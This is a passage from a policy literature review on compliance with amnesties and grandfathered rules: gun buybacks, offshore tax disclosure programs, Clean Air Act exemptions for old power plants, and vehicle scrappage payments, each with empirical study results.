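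Convenience probably helped as well, though it is hard to say how much. New Zealand police held 605 local events, each with about 25 staff, and half of the people who attended waited less than 30 minutes. Police also let 43 gun dealers accept guns for a fee of NZ$50 per application. Dealers took in about 11% of the total, but many of the owners who used them might otherwise have gone to an event. Canada sends mobile units from town to town, where owners with appointments can hand over guns without leaving their cars (Walker, *Federal 'assault style' gun buy-back program makes MB debut*, 2026). New South Wales opened with six police stations (The Queenslander, *Buyback bookings*, 2026), which is very few for 50,000 affected owners.

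Licensing made it easier to pay lawful owners but did much less to reach anyone else. New Zealand paid only people with a valid license. Others could hand in guns without being prosecuted but received no payment. Guns surrendered this way made up 8.7% of the total, and the rest came from people the police already knew as gun owners.

Records of individual guns were more useful. New Zealand police telephoned the owners of registered military-style guns and could see which guns had not been handed in. When Canada's amnesty ends, its firearms registrar plans to write to owners who still have banned guns on record and pass their details to local police if they do nothing. This will work only for models that Canada restricted before the bans. Many of the other banned models were ordinary rifles, for which Canada no longer has records.

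## Tax and bank records on voluntary disclosure programs

Many governments have offered tax evaders reduced penalties for declaring hidden wealth, most of it in foreign accounts. Argentina's 2016 amnesty revealed perhaps 40% of its residents' offshore financial wealth, while programs in the United States and Colombia revealed a tenth or a little more. Low penalties achieved little by themselves, and the best-supported explanation for why people came forward is that the risk of detection was rising.

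### Measuring wealth that owners had hidden

No official count includes hidden accounts, so researchers look for changes in other records when owners start reporting them. In *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2020) linked US tax returns, applications to disclosure programs, and the annual reports Americans must file if their foreign accounts together exceed $10,000. This let the researchers follow the same people before and after they first reported an account.

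Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha (2019), in *Can Wealth Taxation Work in Developing Countries?*, matched Colombian tax returns by name to the Panama Papers, the leaked files of Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies. The match identified 1,208 taxpayers without relying on their honesty. In the year they set up an offshore company, the assets they reported in Colombia fell by about 11%, which suggests they used the companies to hide wealth. The leak doesn't cover Colombians who used other firms.

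For Argentina, *Revealing 21% of GDP in Hidden Assets* (Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo, 2025) relies on published totals by wealth bracket, which cannot be used to follow individuals. The totals still show a clear change, with the number of tax returns declaring foreign assets rising from 28,816 in 2015 to 118,368 in 2016.

Coverage also depends on the total amount of offshore wealth, which economists can only estimate.

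| Program | Who disclosed | Value disclosed | Approximate coverage of offshore wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2009 | About 50,000 people, 15,000 of them through the official program | About $100 billion | 10% |
| Argentina, 2016–17 | About 255,000 people and firms | $117 billion (21% of GDP), including assets in Argentina | 40% |
| Colombia, 2015–17 | 11,927 people | $5.3 billion (1.7% of GDP), including assets in Colombia | 9–18% |

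The US percentage is the $100 billion divided by an estimate of about $1 trillion for all American offshore wealth. Owners had already reported some of that wealth, so the share of hidden wealth disclosed was higher. The Argentine percentage is disclosed foreign investments and deposits, worth about 15% of GDP, divided by an estimate of 36.5% of GDP for 2007, nine years before the amnesty. Colombians disclosed foreign assets worth 1.4% of GDP, and the range comes from assuming that another 6.2% to 15% of GDP remained hidden.

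### Quiet disclosure in the United States

In July 2008, a US judge allowed the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to demand information about the American customers of the Swiss bank UBS, after a former employee revealed that the bank was helping Americans evade tax. UBS agreed in 2009 to identify 4,450 of its 52,000 US customers. In March 2009, the IRS opened the first of several offshore disclosure programs, the last of which ended in 2018.

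Participants in the 2009 program paid six years of back taxes with interest, a penalty of 20% of those taxes and a further 20% of the value of the assets. In return, they avoided prosecution. Someone outside the program who deliberately failed to report an account risked prison and, for each violation, a penalty of $100,000 or half the balance, whichever was greater.

About 15,000 people joined the US voluntary disclosure program in 2009 and paid $3.4 billion. That year, about 90,000 US residents disclosed foreign accounts for the first time, up from about 40,000 in each year from 2005 to 2008. Johannesen and colleagues attribute the extra 50,000 to the enforcement campaign. About 35,000 of them came forward outside the program, and most of these started reporting their accounts without admitting that they should have done so earlier, a practice known as quiet disclosure.

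This estimate assumes that 2009 would otherwise have resembled 2008, and several comparisons support it. Among US residents outside the program, first-time reports rose by 200% for people with accounts in tax havens and by 65% for people whose foreign accounts were all elsewhere. First-time reports barely changed among people living abroad, who have ordinary reasons to hold a foreign account. First-time reporters outside the program also declared about 63% more investment income the following year, mostly from foreign sources, while their wages did not change.

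Some of the 35,000 had paid their taxes but failed to file the account report, so fewer than 35,000 were former evaders. The rise in investment income is strong evidence that many of the group were evaders, but it does not show exactly how many.

The program's cost helps explain why so many stayed out. Consider a person with a $1 million account and $60,000 in unpaid taxes. Leaving out interest, joining would cost

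$60,000 + $12,000 + $200,000 = $272,000

A quiet discloser would pay nothing for past years unless the IRS investigated. If an investigation led to the back taxes and a single 50% penalty, the bill would be $560,000. Quiet disclosure would then be cheaper on average whenever the chance of investigation was below 49%. With a penalty for each of six years, the bill would be $3.06 million and the threshold would fall to 9%, and fear of prison would lower it further.

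People's choices fit this reasoning. About 45% of program participants had an account in Switzerland, where US enforcement was concentrated, compared with less than 10% of those who reported outside the program because of enforcement. The Cayman Islands, which the campaign did not target, accounted for 10% of the outside group and almost none of the participants.

A program's own statistics are a poor guide to its effect because they omit quiet disclosers, who begin reporting without joining the program. By 2014 the IRS had counted 45,000 disclosures and $6.5 billion in back taxes and penalties, not including quiet disclosures. The IRS collected less for past years from quiet disclosers, but it received accurate reports from them afterward. Johannesen and colleagues estimate that the 2009 disclosures raised tax revenue by $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a year, mostly from people outside the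 program.

In Argentina, by contrast, nearly all disclosures went through the amnesty. Its lower cost may be one reason, since participants paid at most 15% of the assets' value and owed no back taxes.

### Leaks and reports from foreign banks

Colombia provides the best evidence that the threat of detection leads people to disclose. Its program let evaders declare hidden wealth in 2015, 2016 or 2017. On April 3, 2016, a month before that year's deadline, newspapers published the first Panama Papers stories. The tax authority then contacted people named in the files, and within three weeks Colombia and Panama announced an agreement to exchange tax information.

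Before the leak, people later named in the files were about as likely to disclose as others of similar wealth. Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha estimate that, after the leak, the probability of disclosing rose by 27 percentage points more for the named people than for the others. Only about 3% of the others had disclosed in 2015. Neither taxpayers nor officials had expected the leak, so the named people were probably not about to disclose anyway. The estimate combines the effects of the publicity, the tax authority's inquiries and the agreement with Panama.

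Disclosures did not appear to rise among people the files did not name. This suggests that evaders respond much more to the belief that officials have information about them personally than to general news about enforcement. But many of the unnamed people probably had nothing to hide, so a small response among the evaders could be hard to detect.

Of 1,085 people who were named in a leak and had filed tax returns for 2013, 434 disclosed hidden wealth, according to the online appendix to Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha's *Enforcing Wealth Taxes in the Developing World*. The other 60% were not necessarily evaders, since some may have declared their offshore companies or closed them years before.

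The threat of detection probably mattered in Argentina as well. Amnesties in 2009 and 2013–15 revealed assets worth only 1.3% and 0.5% of GDP. In 2014 Argentina committed to the Common Reporting Standard, under which tax authorities automatically exchange information about foreigners' bank accounts. During the 2016 amnesty it also signed agreements with Uruguay, Switzerland and the United States, where Argentines held much of their hidden wealth, and advertised these agreements heavily.

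But in 2016 the new government also cut the wealth tax, was more popular with wealthy Argentines, and made disclosure easier with online instructions and a mobile app. Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo consider the information agreements the most likely main cause but cannot separate their effect from those of the other changes. About a quarter of the disclosed value was foreign real estate and assets inside Argentina, which the agreements did not cover.

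The threat also worked before officials could do much to carry it out. The exchanges did not begin until 2018, and Argentina has prosecuted very few offshore evaders. Owners seem to have acted on what they expected the tax authority to learn, much as the models of declaration predict.

Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo review research from two other countries that supports the importance of third-party reports. In Switzerland, more people used a standing amnesty after the country adopted the Common Reporting Standard. Researchers estimated that the standard closed about 70% of the gap in Denmark between the tax due on offshore wealth and the tax paid.

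### Deadlines and penalties

Many evaders wait until disclosure is about to become more expensive. Argentina charged 10% on large holdings of most assets until the end of December 2016 and 15% afterward. It collected 61% of all penalty revenue in December and another 19% in March 2017, the final month. The agreements with Switzerland and the United States, signed in November and December, may have contributed to the December peak, but no such event explains the March peak.

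Argentina's previous amnesty had a much weaker deadline. The government planned it for three months in 2013 but extended it nine times, until December 2015. Only about 16,000 people took part. The extensions may have discouraged people from acting, although the government may also have extended the amnesty because so few had come forward.

Most Colombian participants also waited until the last year, even though the penalty had risen from 10% of the disclosed value in 2015 to 13% in 2017. In December 2016, Colombia made tax evasion a crime punishable by up to nine years in prison. Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha cannot tell whether the deadline or the threat of prison had more effect. The late rush in both countries is good evidence that deadlines affect when people disclose, but many of the late participants might have disclosed eventually anyway.

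Penalty size explains little of the difference in results between Argentina's amnesties. The 2013–15 amnesty charged no penalty and led to the least disclosure. The 2009 amnesty charged up to 8%, and the 2016 amnesty, which was far more successful, charged up to 15%.

An evader's decision to disclose should depend largely on how the amnesty's price compares with the cost of getting caught later. An advertisement from Argentina's tax authority described a property worth 3 million pesos that its owner had not declared for five years. Disclosing it during the amnesty would cost the owner 150,000 pesos, while getting caught afterward would cost 6 million. Ignoring future taxes, disclosure would be cheaper on average if the chance of getting caught exceeded 2.5%.

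None of these governments varied the penalty at random, so the evidence does not show how many more people a lower penalty would attract. Argentina waived the penalty for anyone who put a third of the disclosed wealth into certain Treasury bonds or domestic funds for five years. Most participants paid the penalty instead, which suggests that some owners will pay to keep control of their assets.

### Reporting after disclosure

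Disclosure had lasting effects in both Argentina and Colombia. Five years after Argentina's amnesty, total declared wealth was still more than 50% above its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation. Colombians who disclosed in 2015 reported about 49% more net wealth over the next three years than they would have if they had followed non-disclosers' trend. They also owed 39% more income tax. The two groups had followed similar trends before the program, which makes the comparison more convincing.

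An owner who has declared an account cannot easily omit it the next year without attracting attention. This helps the tax authority but exposes the owner to later tax increases. In 2016, Argentina's government encouraged participation in its voluntary disclosure program by cutting the wealth tax and discussing its abolition. In 2019, a new government raised the top rate on foreign assets to 2.25%, and the effective rate on the richest 0.01% of adults rose from 0.25% to 2%. People who had kept their wealth hidden avoided the increase.

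Gun owners who refuse to register often fear a similar change of policy. In Argentina, the higher tax also seems to have reduced the wealth people reported. Declared wealth fell among the very richest after 2019, and more Argentines moved their tax residence to Uruguay. Paying the tax may itself explain some of the fall in declared wealth.

### New evasion and repeated amnesties

Reducing the penalties for people who confess may also make evasion less risky. Langenmayr (2015), in *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes*, tested this using the 2009 US program. She compared American-owned deposits in offshore centers with a synthetic control group, a weighted combination of other countries' deposits used to estimate what would have happened without the program. American deposits rose relative to the control group, and she concluded that the program had increased evasion.

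This evidence is useful but less direct than the results from individual tax records. Not all deposits involve evasion, and the program began during a financial crisis and a crackdown on Swiss banks, which could also have affected deposits. Some Americans may have stopped using shell companies and put accounts in their own names, which could increase recorded American deposits without new evasion. Langenmayr's finding is compatible with Johannesen and colleagues' because a program can reveal old accounts while encouraging other people to open new ones.

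In the World Economic Forum's *Do tax evaders really blow the whistle on themselves?* (2015), Langenmayr recommends voluntary disclosure programs if the main goal is to raise revenue after administrative costs. She also advises governments that expect detection to improve to consider higher fines for people who disclose. The IRS similarly raised its main offshore penalty with each new program, while offering easier terms for minor violations.

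Argentina had held five amnesties since 1983 by the time its 2016 program ended, so it is a good place to look for the harm that theory predicts from repeated amnesties. Waiting could save evaders money. Someone with a large foreign account could skip the 2009 amnesty, which had a maximum penalty of 8%, and disclose in late 2016 for 10%. In the meantime, that person would have avoided seven years of wealth tax at up to 1.25% a year, or as much as 8.75% of the account's value.

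Repeated amnesties did not prevent the 2016 program from succeeding. They may still have increased the hidden wealth it had to reach, but one country's history cannot show how much people would have hidden without them.

Argentina introduced another amnesty in 2024, but officials had not released the amounts declared when Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo completed their June 2025 paper. It would be useful to know how much of the newly declared wealth already existed in July 2016, the cutoff for the earlier program. Wealth hidden by then would belong to people who passed up the 2016 offer, and newer wealth would show how much evasion continued or began afterward.

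## Plant-level studies of power stations exempted from the Clean Air Act's rules for new plants

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set national emission limits for new power stations and left existing ones to the states. Unlike most gun registries and tax amnesties, it gave owners no deadline, and an old plant kept its exemption until its owner substantially modified or replaced it. *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (Heutel, 2010) reports that 87% of US power station boilers were still exempt from the federal standards in 1985.

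### Separate rules for new and old plants

The main pollutant at issue was sulfur dioxide, which comes mostly from burning coal, harms the lungs and causes acid rain. Plant owners can reduce emissions by buying low-sulfur coal or by installing a scrubber, a device that removes the gas from a plant's exhaust. Under the 1970 law, large boilers whose construction began after 1971 could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. Some could meet this limit by burning low-sulfur coal, without a scrubber.

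After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, owners of large new boilers had to obtain a construction permit, through a process called New Source Review, and remove up to 90% of the sulfur dioxide that their coal would otherwise produce. In practice, this meant installing a scrubber. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites official estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler costs $25 million to $150 million to install and $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run. Permits for new coal boilers took 16 months on average between 2002 and 2014.

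Lawmakers expected the exemption to disappear by itself, because they thought a power station lasted about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 or so coal plants then over 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But more than 40% of the coal boilers operating in 1977 were still running in 2018.

There is no complete federal record of which boilers were exempt. A large utility boiler was exempt if construction had begun before September 18, 1978, but some of these boilers did not start up until years later. For boilers that started up between 1981 and 1988, Bialek and colleagues had to ask state agencies, and in some cases the plants themselves, when construction had begun.

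### How a modification ends the exemption

An old plant loses its exemption from New Source Review through a "modification." The test has four steps:

1. The owner makes a physical change to the plant or changes how it operates.
2. The owner decides whether the work is routine maintenance, repair or replacement, which does not count.
3. If the work is not routine, the owner compares the plant's past yearly emissions with those expected afterward.
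4. If emissions would rise significantly (by at least 40 tons a year for sulfur dioxide), and cuts elsewhere at the plant do not offset the increase, the owner needs a permit and modern pollution controls.

The owner makes the first judgment at each step, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may not learn of a disputed project for years. The law also left a lot to interpretation. The Cato Institute's *New Source Review*, which is critical of the program, says the EPA provided few firm rules and preferred to negotiate with owners case by case.

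The second step caused the first major dispute, over the Wisconsin Electric Power Company's (WEPCO's) aging Port Washington plant. WEPCO wanted to replace major components to keep the plant running for many more years. In 1988 EPA considered the work's nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost, and decided that it was not routine. A federal appeals court agreed in 1990, but it rejected EPA's assumption that the renovated plant would run at full capacity all year. EPA then let utilities forecast their actual emissions instead.

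In November 1999 the Justice Department sued seven utilities, alleging that they had rebuilt old plants without permits and passed the work off as maintenance. This campaign was still producing settlements more than 13 years later, according to Power Magazine's *The New Permit for Old Power Plants*.

A suit against Duke Energy followed in 2000. By the late 1980s, some of Duke's exempt plants had deteriorated so badly that they were often or always out of service. Bialek and colleagues recount from court documents that Duke replaced or redesigned parts of these plants' boilers between 1988 and 2000, at several times the original cost of the entire generating unit.

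Duke argued that a project increases emissions only if the plant pollutes more per hour. Suppose an unreliable boiler runs for 5,000 hours a year and emits 2 tons of sulfur dioxide an hour, or 10,000 tons a year. After a repair it runs for 7,000 hours at the same rate and emits 14,000 tons. Emissions have not increased under an hourly test, but under an annual test they have risen by 4,000 tons, a hundred times the threshold. In 2007 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Duke's argument, ruling that EPA could use an hourly test for its performance standards and an annual one for permits, even though both rest on the same definition in the law.

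### What the studies measured

The exemption's effect is hard to measure mainly because exempt plants are also older. Maloney and Brady (1988), in *Capital Turnover and Marketable Pollution Rights*, dealt with this by comparing places with stricter and looser regulation, measuring strictness by state air quality agencies' spending. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, instead estimated how regulation affected the age of utilities' equipment and how age affected emissions.

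Heutel built a model of an owner who decides each year whether to replace a boiler, add a scrubber or buy cleaner coal, and how much fuel to burn. An owner who replaces an exempt boiler loses the exemption. Heutel relied on boilers between 16 and 25 years old, some of which were exempt and some not, to separate the effect of the exemption from the effect of age. He then simulated what owners would have done under other rules.

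*Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) examined what happened at exempt coal plants when EPA began to enforce the modification rule more strictly. *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival* (Coysh, Johnstone and colleagues, 2020) compared countries that differed in how much stricter their limits were for new coal plants than for old ones. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025; the published version of the 2022 draft) compared exempt and regulated US boilers while accounting for each state's sulfur rules.

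| Study | Data | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Maloney and Brady | US power plants, 1974–79 | Older equipment where state agencies spent more |
| Nelson and colleagues | 44 US utilities, 1969–83 | Regulation made equipment 3.29 years (24.6%) older; age had no significant effect on emissions |
| Heutel | About 1,800 US boilers a year, 1985–95 | Ending the exemption in 1985 would have cut 1995 emissions by 60% |
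| Bushnell and Wolfram | US coal plants | Stricter enforcement reduced investment in vulnerable plants, with no discernible effect on emissions |
| Coysh and colleagues | Coal units in 31 countries, 1962–2012 | Later retirement where rules for new and old plants differed more |
| Bialek-Gregory and colleagues | US coal boilers | Exempt boilers were 60% less likely to retire in a given year and ran about 1,150 more hours a year |

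### Agreement on plant lifetimes

The studies generally show that stricter rules for new power stations kept old ones running longer, as the theory of vintage-differentiated regulation predicts. In the 2025 study, exemption cut a boiler's yearly chance of retirement by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. At those rates, 72% of exempt boilers would still be running after 20 years, compared with 44% without the exemption.

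Each study has weaknesses. Maloney and Brady's result could arise without any effect of regulation, because a state may spend more on air quality when it has many old, dirty plants. Bialek and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of the exemption from that of the exempt boilers' older technology. They argue this probably makes their estimate of survival too low, since owners would normally retire less efficient boilers sooner. The evidence from 31 countries is reassuring because it does not depend on one American cutoff date.

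The result may not extend to other industries. Bialek and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Arik Levinson that found the exemption had no significant effect on the age of commercial printing and paint manufacturing facilities.

Studies whose data begin around 1970 or later may also miss how utilities acted in anticipation of the law. Lewis and Severnini (2021) collected data on nearly every US fossil-fuel power plant from 1938 to 1994. They found large, lasting drops in productivity at plants in counties the government had designated as too polluted, and concluded that researchers without data from long before the law would substantially underestimate the loss.

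Exempt plants eventually began to close in large numbers, but mostly for other reasons. *The roles of energy markets and environmental regulation* (Linn and McCormack, 2019) finds that natural gas prices and electricity consumption explain nearly all the coal plant retirements in the eastern United States between 2005 and 2015.

### Disagreement on investment and emissions

Nelson and colleagues found no significant link between older equipment and higher emissions, while Heutel attributed a large share of emissions to the exemption. Much of this disagreement comes from comparing the law with different alternatives. Nelson and colleagues estimated that emissions would have been 34.6% higher with no regulation, while Heutel estimated that applying the standards to every plant would reduce emissions by 60%. Both estimates can be right, because a rule that exempts old plants may be much better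 than no rule and still leave most of the pollution in place.

Heutel also simulated looser standards for new plants, under which owners replaced more boilers but emissions rose because many of the replacements burned coal instead of oil or gas. The strict standards therefore slowed replacement without making pollution worse overall, which helps explain why earlier researchers found that equipment was older but emissions had not increased.

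Heutel also reports that exempt boilers made up 85% of all boilers but burned only 7% of the fuel. Boilers that burned so little fuel could hardly have caused most of the emissions, so either the 60% figure or the 7% figure is probably wrong.

Estimates of the harm vary even more. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues put the damage from the exemption's additional sulfur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year, compared with up to $65 billion in the 2022 draft. They still found that the exemption increased emissions, but the cost remains very uncertain.

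The exemption seems to have discouraged investment in both new and old plants. In Heutel's model, stricter standards lead owners to build fewer new boilers. Bushnell and Wolfram found that owners of old plants also invested less when they feared a project would trigger New Source Review. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, an earlier draft by Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), contained suggestive evidence that plants lasted longer where the rules were strictest.

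Researchers also disagree about whether enforcement reduced pollution. Bushnell and Wolfram found no discernible effect on emissions, but Bialek and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Nathaniel Keohane and coauthors in which plants cut emissions when an EPA lawsuit became more likely. An owner can cut emissions quickly by buying cleaner coal, without new investment.

### Sulfur dioxide trading and other rules for all plants

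In 1990 Congress created the Acid Rain Program, which capped utilities' national sulfur dioxide emissions and let utilities trade emission allowances (Burtraw and Swift 1996, *A New Standard of Performance*). Owners of covered plants needed an allowance for every ton emitted, regardless of the plant's age. The program started with the largest boilers in 1995 and later covered nearly all those above 25 megawatts, so it reached far more existing boilers than the modification rule had.

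The government gave existing plants free allowances based on the fuel they had burned between 1985 and 1987. This still favored existing owners, but they kept receiving allowances after closing a plant. Under New Source Review, by contrast, an owner who replaced an old boiler lost the exemption, so owners had a reason to keep old boilers running.

Trading reduced the advantage of old plants only when allowances were expensive. For the boiler that emits 10,000 tons a year, a scrubber that removes 90% of emissions would save 9,000 allowances a year. At $860 a ton, the highest price in Bialek and colleagues' data, these were worth $7.7 million. Under a later program that began in 2015, allowances cost between $1 and $5, so the same reduction was worth at most $45,000 a year, far less than the cost of running the scrubber.

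Bialek and colleagues found that the exemption also had less effect on survival and operating hours in states with strict sulfur limits and in areas that failed federal air quality standards. Many owners of exempt boilers eventually switched to cleaner coal or installed scrubbers, and the damage from the exemption declined but did not disappear. The 2025 study found that the exemption was still affecting retirements and operating hours decades after it began, despite the later rules.

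### New Source Review in 2026

The modification test remains in dispute. As introduced, the U.S. Congress' *New Source Review Permitting Improvement Act* would count a change as an increase only if a plant's maximum hourly emission rate rose. That is close to the test Duke wanted, and under it the repaired boiler that runs 2,000 more hours a year would not need a permit. A House committee approved an amended version 28 to 23 in January 2026, and the bill reached the House calendar in April, according to wtfvote.us' *New Source Review Permitting Improvement Act* (2025).

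EPA has focused on speeding up new construction. In May 2026 it proposed letting developers lay foundations, pipes and wiring before they receive an air permit (Waters 2026, *EPA Data Center Permits Raise Local Concerns*). The NRDC Action Fund objects in *Help Stop Data Centers from Polluting Your Air* that regulators will find it hard to refuse a permit once a company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars. The proposal, which was not known to be final by mid-September, would change when work can begin but not which repairs end an old plant's exemption.

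EPA has also cut back some of the rules that covered old plants. On September 14, EPA (2026) repealed most of its 2024 limits on power plants' carbon emissions, including those for existing coal plants and for coal plants undergoing large modifications. In July, EPA (2026) stated in guidance that the Acid Rain Program does not apply to power plants unconnected to the public grid. Some data centers now use such plants, which can therefore operate outside the program's cap even though they are new.

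### Choosing the event that ends an exemption

A modification is a poor trigger for ending an exemption because the owner controls it and it is often desirable. In Grist's *Moving beyond vintage differentiated regulation*, Stavins argues that New Source Review discourages maintenance and that old and new plants should face the same incentives. An owner who would lose an exemption by making a plant more efficient has a reason to leave it inefficient. A change of use triggers BIS's remote access rule for AI chips, and an owner can likewise avoid that trigger by keeping the same customers.

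The event should also be easy for officials to verify. The date construction started was hard to establish for some boilers. Whether a repair was routine was harder to establish, because it depended on engineering records that the owner held and on five factors that a court might weigh differently from EPA.

Ending exemptions at a fixed age would avoid both problems. If Congress had written its own assumption into the law by ending each boiler's exemption after 30 years, every boiler operating in 1977 would have come under the standards by 2007. Owners could have planned for the date, and repairing a boiler would not have brought it forward. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the New Source Review Program Needs Reform* similarly proposes an overall emissions cap that would apply after a set period rather than when a plant is modified.

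However, some owners would have to install expensive controls on plants with only a few years left. A government could instead let them close those plants by a binding date, which would cost less and still end the pollution. It would have to resist pressure to postpone that date, unlike Canada, which has repeatedly extended its gun amnesties.

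## Studies of vehicle scrappage payments and diesel retrofit mandates

US emission standards for cars, like those for power stations, applied mainly to new models. By the early 1990s, cars made before 1980 accounted for 8% of the miles Americans drove but about 40% of cars' hydrocarbon emissions on a hot summer day, according to Resources for the Future's *Will Speeding the Retirement of Old Cars Improve Air Quality*. Strict standards for new cars can also delay the scrapping of old ones, as Gruenspecht's model predicts.

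Governments have paid owners to scrap old vehicles and ordered owners to retrofit or replace them. The US payment programs with usable figures reached only a few percent of the eligible vehicles, many of them near the end of their lives. Compliance with California's diesel truck rule reached 98% of registered trucks after the state began refusing to register noncompliant ones, but some trucks may have left the register without ever complying.

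### Cash for Clunkers

In the summer of 2009, during a deep recession, the US government offered people $3,500 or $4,500 toward a new car if they gave up an old one for scrap. The program, known as Cash for Clunkers, was meant to help carmakers and save fuel. Under the eligibility rules described in *Cash for Corollas* (Hoekstra, Puller and West, 2017), the old vehicle had to have an official rating of 18 miles per gallon (mpg) or less, run under its own power and be no more than 25 years old. The same owner had to have registered and insured it for the past year, which kept people from buying an old vehicle just to claim the money. The new car had to achieve at least 22 mpg, and the larger payment required an improvement of at least 10 mpg over the old vehicle.

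According to Mian and Sufi's *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus* (2010), buyers turned in 677,842 vehicles under the US Cash for Clunkers program, which cost $2.85 billion. In their data, eligible vehicles made up at least 17% of the automobiles in the average city. The program scrapped roughly 0.5% of all US cars, so it probably reached no more than 3% of the eligible ones.

Germany ran a larger program the same year and replaced 2 million cars, or 4.8% of its fleet, according to *Vehicle scrappage policies for transportation decarbonization* (Woody, Stolper and colleagues, 2024). But German dealers only had to deliver the old cars to a junkyard, and people illegally resold and exported up to 50,000 of them. US dealers had to replace each engine's oil with sodium silicate, which permanently disabled the engine.

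### Purchases that would have happened anyway

Some people who used Cash for Clunkers would have bought a new car that summer anyway. Researchers estimated how many by comparing buyers with people or places that the program affected less.

Mian and Sufi compared 957 US cities to estimate how the Cash for Clunkers program affected car sales. They counted the eligible vehicles in each city in 2008, before the program existed, and divided that number by the new cars its residents had bought in 2004. Sales trends were similar in cities with many clunkers and cities with few until July 2009, when sales rose much faster in the cities with many. In the published version (2012), they attribute 370,000 extra purchases to the program. They treat the cities with the fewest clunkers as unaffected, but those cities had some eligible vehicles too, so the true number could be higher.

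Li, Linn and Spiller (2013), in *Evaluating "Cash-for-Clunkers"*, used Canada as the comparison and also arrived at about 370,000. The agreement is reassuring because different things could bias the two estimates: local differences between American cities in the first, and differences between the two national economies in the second.

Hoekstra and colleagues used records of 4.5 million Texas households to compare those whose oldest vehicle was rated at 18 mpg, which just qualified, with those whose oldest vehicle was rated at 19 mpg, which just missed. This method, called regression discontinuity, is convincing here because the two groups were otherwise much alike and nobody could change a car's official rating. They found that nearly 60% of the Texans who used the two-month program would have bought a new car in that period anyway.

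This method measures the effect only near the cutoff, so it may miss a stronger response among owners of the least efficient vehicles, who had more cars to choose from. The owner of an 18-mpg car needed a new car rated at 28 mpg or more to get the full $4,500, while the owner of a 14-mpg car needed only 24.

Green, Melzer and colleagues give the highest estimate in *Accelerator or Brake?*, which compared owners of eligible vehicles with owners of similar ineligible ones. They also found that few people who still owed money on their old vehicle took part, because they had to repay the loan first.

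| Study | Comparison | Extra purchases | Share that would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mian and Sufi | Cities with many and few clunkers | 370,000 | 45% |
| Li and colleagues | United States and Canada | 370,000 | 45% |
| Hoekstra and colleagues | Texas households just above and below the cutoff | About 280,000, if Texas was typical | Nearly 60% |
| Green and colleagues | Owners of eligible and similar ineligible vehicles | About 500,000 | 26% |

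The program also mostly brought forward purchases that would have happened within months. Mian and Sufi found that people in cities with many clunkers bought fewer cars than people elsewhere in the months after the program, and by March 2010 the difference in total purchases had almost disappeared. In Texas, households that had narrowly missed eligibility had bought as many cars as eligible households within eight months of the program's end. Eligible households bought smaller cars to meet the fuel-economy rule and spent about $7,600 less on each, so Hoekstra and colleagues conclude that the program reduced carmakers' revenue.

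None of these figures measures extra scrapping, although Woody and colleagues treat them as if they did. Without Cash for Clunkers, a person who would have bought a new car anyway might have traded in the old one, and the dealer could have sold it to somebody who would have driven it for years. The program destroyed that car early even though it caused no extra sale. Its effect on the stock of old cars therefore depends on how much longer people would have driven them. Woody and colleagues cite one estimate of 22,000 miles per vehicle, or about two years at 11,000 miles a year.

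### Old cars sold in Delaware and the San Francisco Bay Area

Smaller programs provide better evidence on which cars owners give up. In the fall of 1992, the power company USGen wanted to buy and scrap 125 old cars in Delaware to offset pollution from transporting coal. It offered $500 per car, first to owners of 1,034 cars that had failed an emissions test even after repairs, then to about 3,000 randomly chosen owners of pre-1980 cars. Researchers surveyed the people who sold and a sample of those who refused.

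Alberini, Harrington and McConnell (1995), in *Determinants of Participation in Accelerated Vehicle-Retirement Programs*, modeled which owners would sell their cars at different prices. In a second paper (1996), they related the lowest price an owner would accept to the car's remaining life. Resources for the Future published their main estimates. At $500, owners would sell 4.3% of Delaware's pre-1980 cars. Those cars would otherwise have lasted about 1.7 more years, compared with 4.2 years for the average pre-1980 car.

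This is adverse selection with a number attached. A program that assumed its cars were average would overstate the driving it prevented by a factor of about 2.5. Coverage also looks different if each car's weight is its remaining life:

4.3% × 1.7 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 1.7%

The cars sold and the cars kept covered similar distances each year, so the program would remove about 1.7% of the driving that the old cars had left. At $700, the model predicts that owners would sell 13% of the cars, with 2.1 years left on average, which would remove about 6.5% of the remaining driving. Raising the price by 40% would nearly quadruple the effect, but total spending would also rise about fourfold because more owners would sell. The $700 figures are based on what owners said they would accept, and the researchers warn that a large program could raise used-car prices and get fewer cars for the money.

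The Bay Area's buyback has run for much longer, scrapping more than 95,000 vehicles since 1996, or roughly 3,300 a year (Bay Area Air District, 2025). Jennifer Dill's *Scrapping Old Cars*, in ACCESS Magazine, reports her survey of more than 1,200 people who had sold cars to the program for $500 each. They had driven their cars less than the California average and thought the cars would have lasted about three more years. A quarter said they would otherwise have junked the car or donated it to charity, and about 40% said they would have tried to sell it.

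Many sellers seem to have already decided to get rid of their cars. Over half thought they could have sold the car for more than $500, and over a third said the program was simply an easy way to sell. Low-income households were less likely to give up an old car they relied on every day, since $500 would not buy another reliable one, and these cars were often the ones that polluted the most.

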